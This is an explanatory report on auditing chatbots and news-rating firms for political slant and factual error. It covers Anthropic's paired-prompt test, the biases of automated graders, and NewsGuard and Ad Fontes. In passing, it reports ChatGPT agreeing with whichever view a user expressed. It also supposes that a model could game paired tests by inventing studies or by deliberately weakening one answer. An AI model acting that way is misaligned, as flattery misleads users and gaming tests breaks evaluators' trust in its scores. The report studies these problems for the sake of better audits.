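Claude did best of the three in the first test and worst in the last, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Grok was wrong on 5% of Stanford's questions but made errors in 43% of its NewsBench answers. The companies had updated their models between tests, so answer length can't be the whole explanation. Still, a model may be much better at picking one of five options than at writing several paragraphs about the economy, or vice versa.

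Auditors can reduce the effect of length by reporting errors per claim as well as per answer. They should also grade errors by how much harm they could do. An error could count as serious if correcting it would change the answer's conclusion or what a sensible user would do next. By this rule, the Arkansas premium error would be serious, but most stock price errors of a few dollars would not.

### When a true answer looks slanted

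If a user asks a chatbot whether human activity is warming the planet, the accurate answer is yes, and the evidence is overwhelming. Some raters would still score that answer as left-wing, because climate change divides the American parties. Media Bias/Fact Check lists it alongside abortion and immigration as a subject for its social values scale. A false answer saying that scientists are evenly split might score closer to the centre.

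People can perceive accurate answers as slanted, so a developer who trained a model only for a low slant score could make it less accurate. Auditors can prevent this by checking factual claims before they score slant. If the evidence settles a claim, stating it correctly shouldn't count as slant, even if a balanced panel perceives it that way. The panel's perception is still worth publishing, because it shows which accurate answers people are likely to distrust.

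The rest of the climate answer can be slanted. If the chatbot adds that the government should therefore ban petrol cars, it has moved from stating a fact to recommending a policy. Someone can accept the science and oppose the ban because of its cost.

Evidence can't settle some questions, even when everybody agrees on the facts. NewsBench included two prompts on voter identification laws, one with the claim that they protect democracy and the other with the claim that they threaten it. Researchers can estimate how often people impersonate other voters and how many eligible voters lack identification, but how much fraud a country should tolerate to avoid turning away one eligible voter depends on values.

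ChatGPT failed both prompts by agreeing with whichever view the user had expressed. Grok also failed both, because it took the right-wing position each time. Forum AI passed Claude and Gemini, which discussed each view without adopting it. On this question, a balanced answer is also accurate, because a chatbot that declared one side correct would be presenting a value judgement as a fact.

Many answers raise questions of both factual accuracy and slant. Asked why fewer women than men enter technology jobs, Grok said that differences in interests and "cognitive profiles" explain most of the gap. Forum AI cites this as a neutrality failure, but it is a claim about causes, so an auditor should first compare it with the research. If the research contradicts it, the claim is a factual error. If researchers disagree, Grok was overconfident, and overconfidence becomes slant if a model shows it mainly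 when the claim suits one side.

An answer to a question about political corruption is harder to classify. ChatGPT said it wouldn't call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then named Donald Trump as "the clearest top case" on a shortlist. Auditors can check each allegation it cites, but ranking politicians by corruption also requires a judgement about which kinds of misconduct are worst, and ChatGPT should have made that clear.

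Otero and colleagues similarly distinguish the truth of a factual statement from the rightness of an opinion. For a model audit, the practical method is to split each answer into factual claims and judgements. Fact-checkers can mark the claims while a balanced panel rates the judgements, the wording and the choice of what to include.

#### Errors that favour one side

False claims can be slanted too. In a NewsBench comparison of childcare costs, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made errors that exaggerated how unusual the United States is, either by overstating American costs or by understating costs abroad. Left-leaning politicians often argue that American childcare is unusually expensive, so these errors would tend to help their case, whatever caused them.

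Auditors can record whether each political error helps the left, the right, or neither. Many errors, such as a wrong date for a vote, would help neither side and belong only in the accuracy score. Suppose 40 other errors each help the left or the right. If the model has no lean and the errors are independent, about 20 should help the left, and the number would usually fall between 14 and 26. A count of 30 would be good evidence that the model's errors favor the left.

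### Why a combined score hides the difference

Forum AI's most quoted result is that 90% of chatbot answers about the midterm elections were flawed. Bloomberg Government reports that an answer could fail on accuracy, bias or source selection. The judges found a factual error in nearly 36% of election answers, so about 54%, which is most of the flawed answers, must have failed without one. Those answers may have been slanted or used poor sources, but someone who reads the 90% figure will probably assume that chatbots are nearly always wrong.

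Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility rating combines accuracy and slant by adding points. An outlet gets 3 points for High factual reporting and 1 for a Mixed record. It also gets 3 points if it is Least Biased but only 1 if it is Left or Right. An accurate Left or Right outlet therefore gets 4 points from these two parts, the same as a Least Biased outlet with a Mixed record that keeps failing fact checks.

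The same formula could reward a chatbot for giving the false climate answer. The chatbot would lose points on factual reporting but could regain them by appearing less biased.

An auditor can avoid this by sorting the answers into four groups:

| Invented chatbot | Accurate and balanced | Accurate but slanted | Inaccurate but balanced | Inaccurate and slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 35% | 3% | 2% |
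| Second | 60% | 3% | 35% | 2% |

Two chatbots can both fail 40% of the time on a score that combines slant and factual errors, even if the first makes factual errors in 5% of its answers and the second in 37%. A user who knows that the first leans left can ask it for the other side's arguments, but knowing that the second is often wrong doesn't help the user decide which of its answers to distrust.

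## Using automated graders in place of people

Checking every answer by hand for slant and errors soon becomes impractical. If nine people each rated 2,700 answers from each of six models, they would give 145,800 ratings. Large audits therefore often use an automated grader, either a language model or a purpose-built classifier. OpenAI uses one to score bias, and Forum AI tuned several for NewsBench. Automated grading is only worthwhile if the scores are close to those careful people would give.

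### Machine scoring at Ad Fontes

Media Bias/Fact Check bars AI from scoring and advertises itself as "100% Human-Driven". Ad Fontes, by contrast, announced a machine learning model in August 2023 that it had trained on more than 70,000 pieces of content scored by its analysts. The model now scores about 150,000 articles a day, according to Otero and colleagues, which is more than the analysts have scored in total since 2019. Ad Fontes sells these scores to companies that need to judge individual pages.

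Ad Fontes' analysts still rate articles every day, so the company can run the same articles through the model and compare the scores. The model's scores differ from the analysts' by about four points on average, for both bias and reliability. The company considers this "quite accurate" because the standard deviation between its analysts is about three points.

The four points are the average distance between the model's score and the panel's, while the three points describe how much individual analysts vary. It is fairer to compare the model with a fourth analyst who scores the same article alone. If analysts' scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the fourth analyst would, on average, differ from the mean of the other three by about 0.8 × 3 × √(1 + 1/3), or 2.8 points. The model's error is about 45% larger.

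The comparison also depends on whether Ad Fontes measured the spread before or after its analysts discussed their scores, which Otero and colleagues don't specify. If it was after, the analysts' independent scores were further apart, and the model compares better with a fourth analyst. The model and a fourth analyst would be equally accurate if the spread before discussion was about 4.3 points.

The average error also doesn't show which direction a model's mistakes lean. A model that scored every article four points too far left would have the same average error as one that missed by four points in random directions, but only the first would make every outlet look more left-wing than it is.

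The Ad Fontes model scores new articles only from outlets that the analysts have already rated. Articles from one outlet tend to be similar, so a rule that gave each article its outlet's average score might be fairly accurate without using the text. Publishing that rule's error beside the model's would show how much using the text improves accuracy. The four-point figure also doesn't show how well the model would score a chatbot's answers, which come from no outlet and may be written quite differently from news.

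### Anthropic's paired prompts

Auditors can also have a general-purpose language model grade answers using written instructions. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes such a test, and the company has published the prompts and the grader's instructions. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 American political topics with nine types of task for each, including essays, analysis and funny stories. In one pair, quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic*, the model must argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens it.

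The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores three things. For even-handedness, it compares the two answers and chooses A (the first is better), B (the second is better) or C (they are similarly helpful). It judges arguments by their evidence and persuasiveness, stories by their originality and craft, and explanations by their thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. For opposing perspectives, it rates each answer from 1, a confident argument for one side, to 5, an answer hedged so heavily that its position is hard to find. For refusals, it rates how far each answer avoids the request. An answer with warnings or apologies can still count as fully compliant.

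Anthropic uses the probability that the grader assigns to "C", rather than just recording the letter it picks. A language model calculates this probability for each possible next word before it writes one. A pair counts as even-handed if the probability of C is at least 0.5. If the grader gives C 0.45, A 0.35 and B 0.20, the pair fails, even though C is the most likely choice.

For refusals and opposing perspectives, Anthropic adds up the probabilities of the high ratings for each answer, averages the two answers, and applies the same threshold. This can hide a one-sided refusal. If the probability of refusal is 0.90 for the conservative request and 0.05 for the liberal one, the average is 0.475, and the pair does not count toward the refusal rate. The even-handedness score should still catch this case.

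#### The November 2025 results

Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reported the first results, and eWeek gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.1:

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Google's and xAI's models scored higher than Anthropic's, so the Claude grader didn't simply rank Anthropic's models highest. The top four are too close to rank with confidence. For a score of 95%, the standard error is 0.6 points if all 1,350 pairs are independent and 1.8 points if the nine pairs on each topic always pass or fail together, and the true value is somewhere in between. Llama 4's score is far too low to be due to chance, and GPT-5's probably is too.

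Claude Opus 4.1 scored 46% for opposing perspectives and Sonnet 4.5 scored 28%, although their even-handedness scores were almost the same. A model can treat both sides equally by conceding something to the other side in every essay or by never doing so. Anthropic counts a higher opposing perspectives score as better, but someone who asked for a persuasive essay might prefer one without concessions.

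#### Checking the grader with GPT-5

Anthropic had two other models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, grade answers to 250 of the prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was 85%. Anthropic concludes that the models were much more consistent than people. It doesn't report how often Claude's grades matched people's, which an auditor would need to know before replacing human graders with a model.

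Chance also accounts for some of the 92% agreement, because two graders who each pass most pairs will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

Suppose Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each pass 90% of the pairs. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Actual agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56, almost exactly the figure Anthropic reports. Out of 100 pairs, each grader would mark ten as failing, but only six pairs would be marked as failing by both. The graders would often disagree about which pairs are slanted, even though they would mostly agree about which are fine.

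GPT-5's results differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer acknowledged that the issue was complex without doing what the user had asked. It also passed pairs in which one essay was clearly more persuasive than the other. Claude graded these pairs as failures. Claude's stricter reading seems closer to the written criteria, but the difference means that Llama 4's 66% depends partly on the choice of grader.

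For opposing perspectives, Anthropic had to lower Claude's grading threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to make its grades agree with GPT-5's. The lower threshold counts more answers as acknowledging the other side, so the two Claude models' scores of 46% and 28% are useful for comparing them but mean little on their own.

#### The 2026 scores

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for the earlier Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 failed about 23 pairs, compared with about 69 for Mythos 5. It was more even-handed when users asked for funny stories arguing a political position or asked it to convince them of one. It also refused less often (2.1% compared with 5.1%).

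Scores from different months may not be comparable. Anthropic notes that earlier models' results can differ from those it previously published because of "routine evaluation updates". It also describes the grader only as "a Claude grader", so the rise from 94% in November 2025 to 98.3% could partly reflect a different test.

Three newer models scored 99% for even-handedness in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run site, so its account calls for some caution. It tested two of those models on 36 pairs of its own, using a grader from another company, and between 34 and 36 pairs passed. Even passing all 36 pairs wouldn't confirm the 99% score, because a model with a true pass rate of 92% would do so about 5% of the time.

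### What a comparison of two answers can show

An auditor who places single answers on a left-right scale has to decide where the centre is. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out that moderate opinions are political positions too, so no point on the spectrum is neutral. Paired prompts avoid the problem because the grader only has to decide whether two answers are equally good.

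Paired comparisons also remove some of the grader's own errors. Suppose a grader places every text two points too far left. If it scores a model's answers one at a time, the model will look two points more left-wing than it is. But when the grader compares a liberal essay with a conservative one, the error affects both equally and cancels out of the difference between their scores.

Grader errors don't cancel out if they affect only one side. If the grader slightly overrates the persuasiveness of liberal arguments, it will fail some fair pairs for favouring the left and pass some pairs in which the conservative essay is slightly better.

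The order of the answers can also affect the grade. In a related test in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a model choosing between a left-wing and a right-wing option picked the left-wing one 78% of the time when it came first and 61% when it came second. Swapping the order changed 18% of its choices. An auditor can have the grader read each pair in both orders and average the results.

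#### One-sided answers to neutral questions

Every prompt in Anthropic's test favours one side, but many people ask neutral questions, such as whether the country should keep the death penalty. A model that writes equally good essays for and against could answer that question with only arguments for abolition, and the paired test would not detect it.

Something like this may have happened with Claude. Opus 4.7 scored 95% on paired prompts in April 2026, but two months later its successor, Opus 4.8, gave left-only answers to 43% of The Washington Post's questions. The Post's restrictive system prompt explains much of that, but auditors still need neutral questions as well as paired ones.

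#### Unequal evidence

Two requests can mirror each other even when the evidence for the two sides is unequal. If one user asks for research showing that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election and another asks for research showing that it didn't, a model that answers honestly will provide much more evidence to the second. The grader could then mark the model down for being accurate. A model could pass by inventing studies for the first user or by giving the second a deliberately weak answer.

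Anthropic instructs the grader to look for reputable evidence in arguments and accuracy in explanations, which should discourage invention if the grader detects it. Auditors should still group topics where a model may invent facts separately and have fact-checkers score them. Two equally poor answers can also pass, so auditors need to measure the quality of the answers as well.

### The graders' own slant

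Language models seem to make two kinds of political error when they judge texts. They often place texts further left than people do, which would exaggerate a left-wing slant in an audit. They also tend to prefer left-leaning texts and sources, which could hide such a slant by making left-wing answers look good.

#### Placing texts too far left

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the headlines and opening paragraphs of about 1,000 news articles and asked them to choose one of seven labels for each, from Far Left to Far Right. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of Far Left articles but only 2.0% of Far Right ones. Random guessing would have been right 14% of the time.

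Flawed labels may explain part of this. They came from Ground News, a news aggregator that relies on raters such as AllSides and Ad Fontes. AllSides rates whole outlets, so a plain report about a storm could be labeled Far Right because of the outlet that published it. A grader that correctly called the report neutral would then be marked wrong.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested its graders more directly. All three scored one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced answer on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The averages were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5. The graders agreed closely throughout the study, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, yet all of them put the balanced answer left of centre. With only one balanced answer, it is hard to know whether the graders were wrong or the answer leaned slightly left. Testing the graders on a few dozen answers that people from both parties had accepted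 as balanced would settle this question.

Automated graders are better at judging which side a text favours than how strongly it does so. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, six models from six companies agreed with the options' left and right labels 92% of the time. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three graders and three human volunteers scored how far 100 answers leaned, on a scale from −3 to +3. The graders' average score had a correlation of 0.626 with the volunteers' average, so it accounted for about 39% of the variation in that average. The researchers chose these answers from the part of their study where the graders agreed least, so the correlation would probably be higher for typical answers.

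#### Preferring left-leaning texts

In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had seven small open models write Democratic and Republican articles on the same topics. Each model then read its own articles in random order, without labels, and picked the one it preferred. All seven chose the Democratic article more often. Cohere's model was nearly even, at 52%, while Microsoft's Phi-4 chose it 76% of the time.

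The models may have written better Democratic articles. To separate quality from politics, an auditor could have people choose pairs of articles they consider equally good, then see which article in each pair the grader prefers.

Models also rate left-leaning news outlets more generously. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, later updated with models from 2024), Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate the credibility of 7,523 news websites. On the sites with a known political leaning, all nine showed a liberal bias compared with expert ratings. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican strongly shifted its ratings towards that party's outlets.

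The models received only each site's address, so they were judging reputations. Five of the nine confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation with the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has a similar address. This is another reason to remove source names before giving text to an automated grader.

Yang and Menczer also found that the models agreed with each other much more than with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.79 between models and 0.50 between a model and the experts. Averaging the ratings of several of these models therefore helps little. If n graders each have a correlation of r with the experts and s with each other, the correlation between their average and the experts is roughly nr / √(n + n(n − 1)s). For these nine models, that is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for one model alone. If the models had shared no errors, s would have been about 0.25, and their average would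 have had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts.

### Scores that change with the scale

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested whether a grader's score depends on the numbers it can choose from. Five models scored the same texts on 16 scales, including −1 to +1, 1 to 5 and 0 to 20. Some scales allowed only whole numbers and others allowed decimals. Jo and colleagues converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into three equal categories.

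The test of political leaning used 1,700 sentences from American news articles. Changing one feature of the scale moved 13% to 15% of the sentences into a different category, such as from centre to left. At that rate, 52 to 60 answers in an audit of 400 would get a new label, although neither the answers nor the grader had changed. Some of the changes would cancel out in the overall average, but the share of answers labelled left could still change noticeably.

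When Jo and colleagues gave the models a detailed rubric that broke political leaning into parts, the scores were just as sensitive to the scale. Giving the open models more time to reason reduced this sensitivity slightly. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis on at least one other scale. An auditor who compares a grader with a human panel should also give both the same scale, or some of the disagreement may come from the difference in scales.

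### Circular checks

Agreement with published bias ratings is weak evidence that an automated grader works if those ratings were in its training data. AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check publish their ratings online, where companies collect training data for language models. A model that places Breitbart on the right may only be reproducing the AllSides label.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, looked for signs that language models rate news outlets by recalling existing ratings. Three open models rated 47 American and German outlets, and their ratings closely matched Media Bias/Fact Check's. One of the models, GPT-OSS, mentioned at least one rating source in 1.8% of its explanations, usually Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides. It could have used remembered ratings in many other cases without mentioning them, so the close match is weak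 evidence that it can judge an outlet's content.

The Ad Fontes model has a milder version of the problem. Ad Fontes tests it on new articles, so it can't have memorised their scores, but the scores come from the same team of analysts whose work it learned from. If those analysts scored every article about trade unions five points too far left, the model would learn to do the same and would still appear accurate in the test. A separate panel, trained by someone else, could reveal the mistake.

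#### Graders that share a maker with the model

A company that trains a model to be balanced will probably build a grader with the same idea of balance. The model can then score well by meeting the company's standard, even if other people would call its answers slanted. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used Anthropic's 1,350 pairs to test models trained on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader. The researchers warn that the grader may have favoured writing like a related model's, so they treat their results as "directional".

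Auditors can measure this favouritism by having two companies' models grade each other's answers as well as their own. Suppose a Claude grader gives Claude 95% and GPT 89%, while a GPT grader gives Claude 93% and GPT 91%. Claude leads by six points with the Claude grader and by two with the GPT grader. Half the gap between those leads, two points, is the average advantage that a grader gives its own family. A grader that is strict with everyone wouldn't affect this figure, because it lowers both scores equally.

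### How to check a grader

Auditors should start by having people rate a sample of the answers the grader scored, without seeing its scores. A simple random sample wastes much of the raters' time because it includes few failures. If a grader fails 68 of 1,350 pairs, a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten of them. Auditors should instead take all 68, plus 132 chosen at random from the other 1,282. Each of those 132 represents about 9.7 pairs.

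Suppose the people agree that 48 of the 68 failed pairs are uneven, but also find four uneven pairs among the 132 that the grader passed. The estimated total of uneven pairs is then 48 + 4 × 9.7, or about 87. The model's score falls only from 95% to 93.6%, even though the grader missed nearly half of the uneven pairs. With nine raters, this check takes 1,800 judgements, whereas judging every pair would take 12,150.

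The raters should come equally from the left, centre and right, and auditors should report the grader's agreement with each group separately. If a grader agrees with left-leaning raters 88% of the time, centrists 84% and right-leaning raters 68%, the 80% average hides the fact that it judges more like a left-leaning person than a right-leaning one. When Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared three models with separate political groups, all three models' ratings of American outlets were closest to centre-left opinion. Auditors should also report how often the three groups agree with each other, since no grader can agree perfectly with people who disagree with each other.

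The main grader should come from a company whose models aren't in the audit. *Poli-Bias*, for example, used Claude Opus 4.5 and tested no Anthropic models. A second grader, GLM-4.7, rescored every pair of answers, and both graders rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden. The ranking of the models was consistent, and hiding the names made little difference. Two people also rated 50 pairs without seeing the graders' scores, and they agreed reasonably well with Claude. The design is good, but two people are too few to show whether agreement varies with the rater's politics.

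*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) instead used Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, partly because their politics seemed to differ. But a model's politics can be hard to establish. The paper cites conflicting evidence on whether Grok leans left or right, and a new version may lean differently. Whichever graders they choose, auditors should publish each one's scores separately, because an average can hide a disagreement like the one over Llama 4.

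Auditors need to repeat the check whenever the grader changes, including when a company updates the grading model without renaming it. The easiest way is to keep a fixed set of human-rated answers and score it with both the old and new graders. If the old grader passes 94% of the set and the new one passes 96%, a two-point rise in an audited model's published score may have come entirely from the grader. The human ratings show which grader agrees more closely with people. Auditors should also save the old grader's scores, because the company may withdraw that version before the next audit.

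## Testing whether the scores are valid

An automated grader can match a human panel almost perfectly and still be wrong, because the panel may be wrong. Auditors can test a score more thoroughly by checking whether raters who use the same method agree, whether organisations with different methods reach similar results, and whether the score predicts data not used to produce it.

Agreement between raters is the easiest evidence of validity to get, but it is also the weakest, because raters with the same training can make the same mistakes. Agreement between organisations is stronger evidence if they produced their ratings independently. A correct prediction based on the scores is stronger still, but it takes the most work to test.

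### How far rating organisations agree

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings:

| Set | Websites rated |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 |
| A list compiled by Lasser and others | 4,767 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 |
| Iffy index of unreliable sources | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 |
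| Eight professional fact-checkers | 60 |

Together, the sets cover 11,520 websites. Lin and colleagues converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between each pair of sets. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. At 0.86, one set of ratings accounts for about 74% of the variation in the other, but at 0.32 only about 10%. Lin and colleagues call this substantial agreement, a fair description of the highest correlations but a generous one for the lowest.

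Each correlation uses only the sites that both organisations rated. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check had 1,691 sites in common, but NewsGuard and the fact-checkers had just 44. The Iffy index lists only bad sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from it a perfect score, including whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers had given 0. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how the researchers scored the missing sites.

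A correlation also doesn't show whether one organisation is stricter than another. If NewsGuard scored every site 30 points lower than Ad Fontes, their scores would still have a correlation of 1. NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes all gave Breitbart 0.50 or 0.51, but the fact-checkers gave it 0.18. The fact-checkers also gave Common Dreams, a progressive site, 0.03, while Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.75.

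Much of the agreement between raters probably comes from easy cases. Professional raters of news sites will all put Reuters above Infowars, and if a set of sites has many such contrasts, their scores will correlate highly even if they disagree about all the sites in between. Auditors of language models have fewer easy cases, because the leading models are much more alike than Reuters and Infowars are.

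### Shared sources and reputations

The six sets are less independent than they look, because at least three of them depend partly on Dave Van Zandt's site, Media Bias/Fact Check. The Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated low in credibility. The list that Lasser and others compiled for *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) draws on Media Bias/Fact Check, PolitiFact, BuzzFeed News and several other sources.

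That list also agrees closely with NewsGuard about which sites are untrustworthy. For the 1,677 sites in both, *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, on the same scale as kappa. The list's compilers don't name NewsGuard as a source, so this is better evidence than a match with Media Bias/Fact Check would be. But the compilers and NewsGuard's analysts may still have relied on some of the same information about these sites.

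Two organisations' scores can agree because the outlets' reputations influence both, without either set being more accurate. Suppose 40% of the variation in each set comes from the outlets' accuracy, 40% from a shared view of their reputations that is unrelated to accuracy, and 20% from separate errors. The two sets would have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, but each would have a correlation of only √0.4, or 0.63, with the outlets' accuracy. If separate errors replaced the influence of reputation, the correlation between the sets would fall to 0.40, although each would be as accurate as before.

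Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias shared by all their sources would carry over into the combined score they calculated for each site. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* describes a set of 24,000 websites that was inspired largely by their work and compiled from existing public ratings. Agreement between this set and any one of those ratings would prove very little, because the set was built from them.

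### Does NewsGuard mark down conservative outlets?

The Media Research Center, the conservative group that also tests chatbots, has accused NewsGuard of political bias for years. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, reported a 25-point gap between NewsGuard's scores for liberal and right-leaning outlets. The group used AllSides' ratings to classify the outlets. The liberal outlets averaged 91 and the right-leaning ones 66, according to the Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*.

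In December 2024, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). The Washington Free Beacon found that 20 of NewsGuard's executives and advisers gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, while six gave to Republicans. The Free Beacon also acknowledged that the pattern in the ratings has plenty of exceptions. The donations are a good reason to check the ratings, but they don't show that anyone changed a score.

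NewsGuard's *Why We've Just Sued the Government* points to some of the exceptions: NewsGuard scores Fox News above MSNBC, the Washington Examiner above the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller above the Daily Kos. Lin and colleagues' combined scores, which leave out NewsGuard's ratings, also put the Daily Caller (0.47) above the Daily Kos (0.41), but they put MSNBC (0.59) above Fox News (0.53). These few hand-picked pairs can't explain an average gap of 25 points.

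Conservative outlets' lower NewsGuard scores don't prove that NewsGuard is biased. It may judge these outlets more harshly, or more of them may publish false claims and hide their owners.

#### The Complexity Science Hub study

In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) examined how complete and stable NewsGuard's database is. A press release from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Lühring works, says that the team found no evidence of bias against conservative outlets (*NewsGuard*, 2025). Lühring's explanation is that "the US media system is flooded with right-wing sources" that tend not to follow professional editorial practices.

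According to an online summary of *Best practices for source-based research*, right-leaning sites average 26.4 points and left-leaning ones 60.6, a gap of 34. The study did not find a smaller gap than critics claim. Both averages are far below the Media Research Center's, probably because the full database contains thousands of small sites that AllSides doesn't rate. The two sides agree that the gap exists but disagree about its cause.

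The study gives good evidence against one possible cause, that NewsGuard made conservatives look bad by seeking out their worst sites and ignoring equally bad liberal ones. The team checked the database's coverage by hand in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found that it misses almost no news site with substantial traffic and that the missing sites don't favour either side.

The team also found that the ratings have been fairly stable since 2022, but a biased rating can be stable too. Complexity Science Hub also cites Lin and colleagues' finding that NewsGuard agrees with other raters, which adds some support, subject to the problem of shared reputations. Jana Lasser worked on both studies and on one of the lists that Lin and colleagues compared.

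None of these checks shows whether NewsGuard would give the same score to a liberal site and a conservative site with the same record. The team's conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), say of the database, "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it". Only about a third of the sites, most of them American, have a left or right label, so the averages by political side leave out most of the database.

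NewsGuard's critics and defenders could learn more from sites' scores on each of the nine criteria than from their total scores. If conservative sites lose most of their points for poor transparency, it would be hard to blame the analysts, because anyone can check whether a site names its owner and writers. The analysts' judgement matters much more if those sites lose most of their points for failing to present information responsibly.

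Researchers could also match sites by accuracy. Suppose fact-checkers who can't see the source find two serious errors per 100 claims at each of 40 liberal and 40 conservative sites. If NewsGuard gives the liberal sites an average of 85 and the conservative ones 70, accuracy can't explain the 15-point gap. The researchers would then have to check whether differences in transparency explain it.

### Criticism of the Ad Fontes chart

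The Media Research Center has made the same complaint about Ad Fontes. The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying To Influence What News Sites You Visit* reports the center's finding that Ad Fontes marked 64% of left-leaning outlets as reliable but only 32% of right-leaning ones. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for NewsGuard.

A post on ACRLog, a blog for academic librarians, dismissed the company's Media Bias Chart as a meme rather than an information literacy tool. The post argued that a single picture is too crude, that a media company "is not a monolith", and that teachers should give up such "crutches" and teach students to evaluate sources for themselves. It also objected that the chart glorifies the political centre and that its panels include conservatives.

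In Ad Fontes Media's *What the ACRL Blog Critique Misses About the Media Bias Chart*, Vanessa Otero agrees that the chart image simplifies and can't replace teaching. She says the company has never claimed otherwise, that its interactive chart shows the individual articles behind each rating, and that it sells a course in which students rate articles themselves. She adds that the image reaches people who may never meet a librarian. She also rated the ACRL blog post on her own chart as "hyper-partisan left" and "selective/incomplete".

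Otero makes the stronger argument about teaching, since a simple chart can help someone who would otherwise have nothing. But her reply doesn't show that the ratings are right. Students who learn the company's method will probably reach the company's scores whether or not the method is valid.

She has elsewhere treated complaints from both sides as a sign that the chart works. She told Poynter that some people on the left call the company "neoliberal shills" while some on the right call it leftist. Given the hostile media effect, partisans on both sides would probably complain about any chart, even one that placed outlets at random.

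#### False balance

The librarians' objection to conservative analysts reflects a broader worry about false balance. If one side believes something untrue, a panel that weights both sides equally could treat the truth as just one opinion. Otero answers that right-leaning analysts, like their colleagues, rated claims of fraud in the 2020 election as false or misleading. The company could prove this by publishing those scores separately for left, centre and right analysts.

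Balance is easier to defend when rating slant than when rating facts. Otero says the chart tries to show where the middle of American politics is "without taking a position on what it 'should be'". That is a reasonable description of the bias scale. But an accurate outlet too far from the middle can't get the company's "Reliable News Source" badge, so the badge rewards being near the centre.

#### One axis

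A writer for Poynter asked why the chart placed The New York Times to the left of "TrueAnon", a podcast that grew out of conspiracy theories about Jeffrey Epstein, and placed Russell Brand's podcast closer to the middle than The Washington Post. Otero replied in Poynter (2023) that her analysts score content, not the hosts' politics, and that TrueAnon mixes comedy and true crime with loose political commentary. She added that "middle" does not mean "reliable". Her answer is consistent with her method, but a reader who sees only the left-right position could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

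Outlets can also reach a similar score in different ways. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) scored 3.5 million segments of American television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The researchers had GPT-4o score a sample and trained a smaller model to score the rest. They also recorded eight features of each segment, such as whether it supported a party's views or blamed a party for something.

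A single score doesn't show whether an outlet mainly supports one side or attacks the other, or which subjects it covers. Fox News supported Republican views in 70% of its segments and was negative about Democratic ones in 62%. MSNBC was negative about Republican views in 53% of its segments and supported Democratic ones in 39%. ABC, CBS and NBC scored almost exactly 50, partly because about three-quarters of their airtime went to crime and to miscellaneous subjects such as weather and sport.

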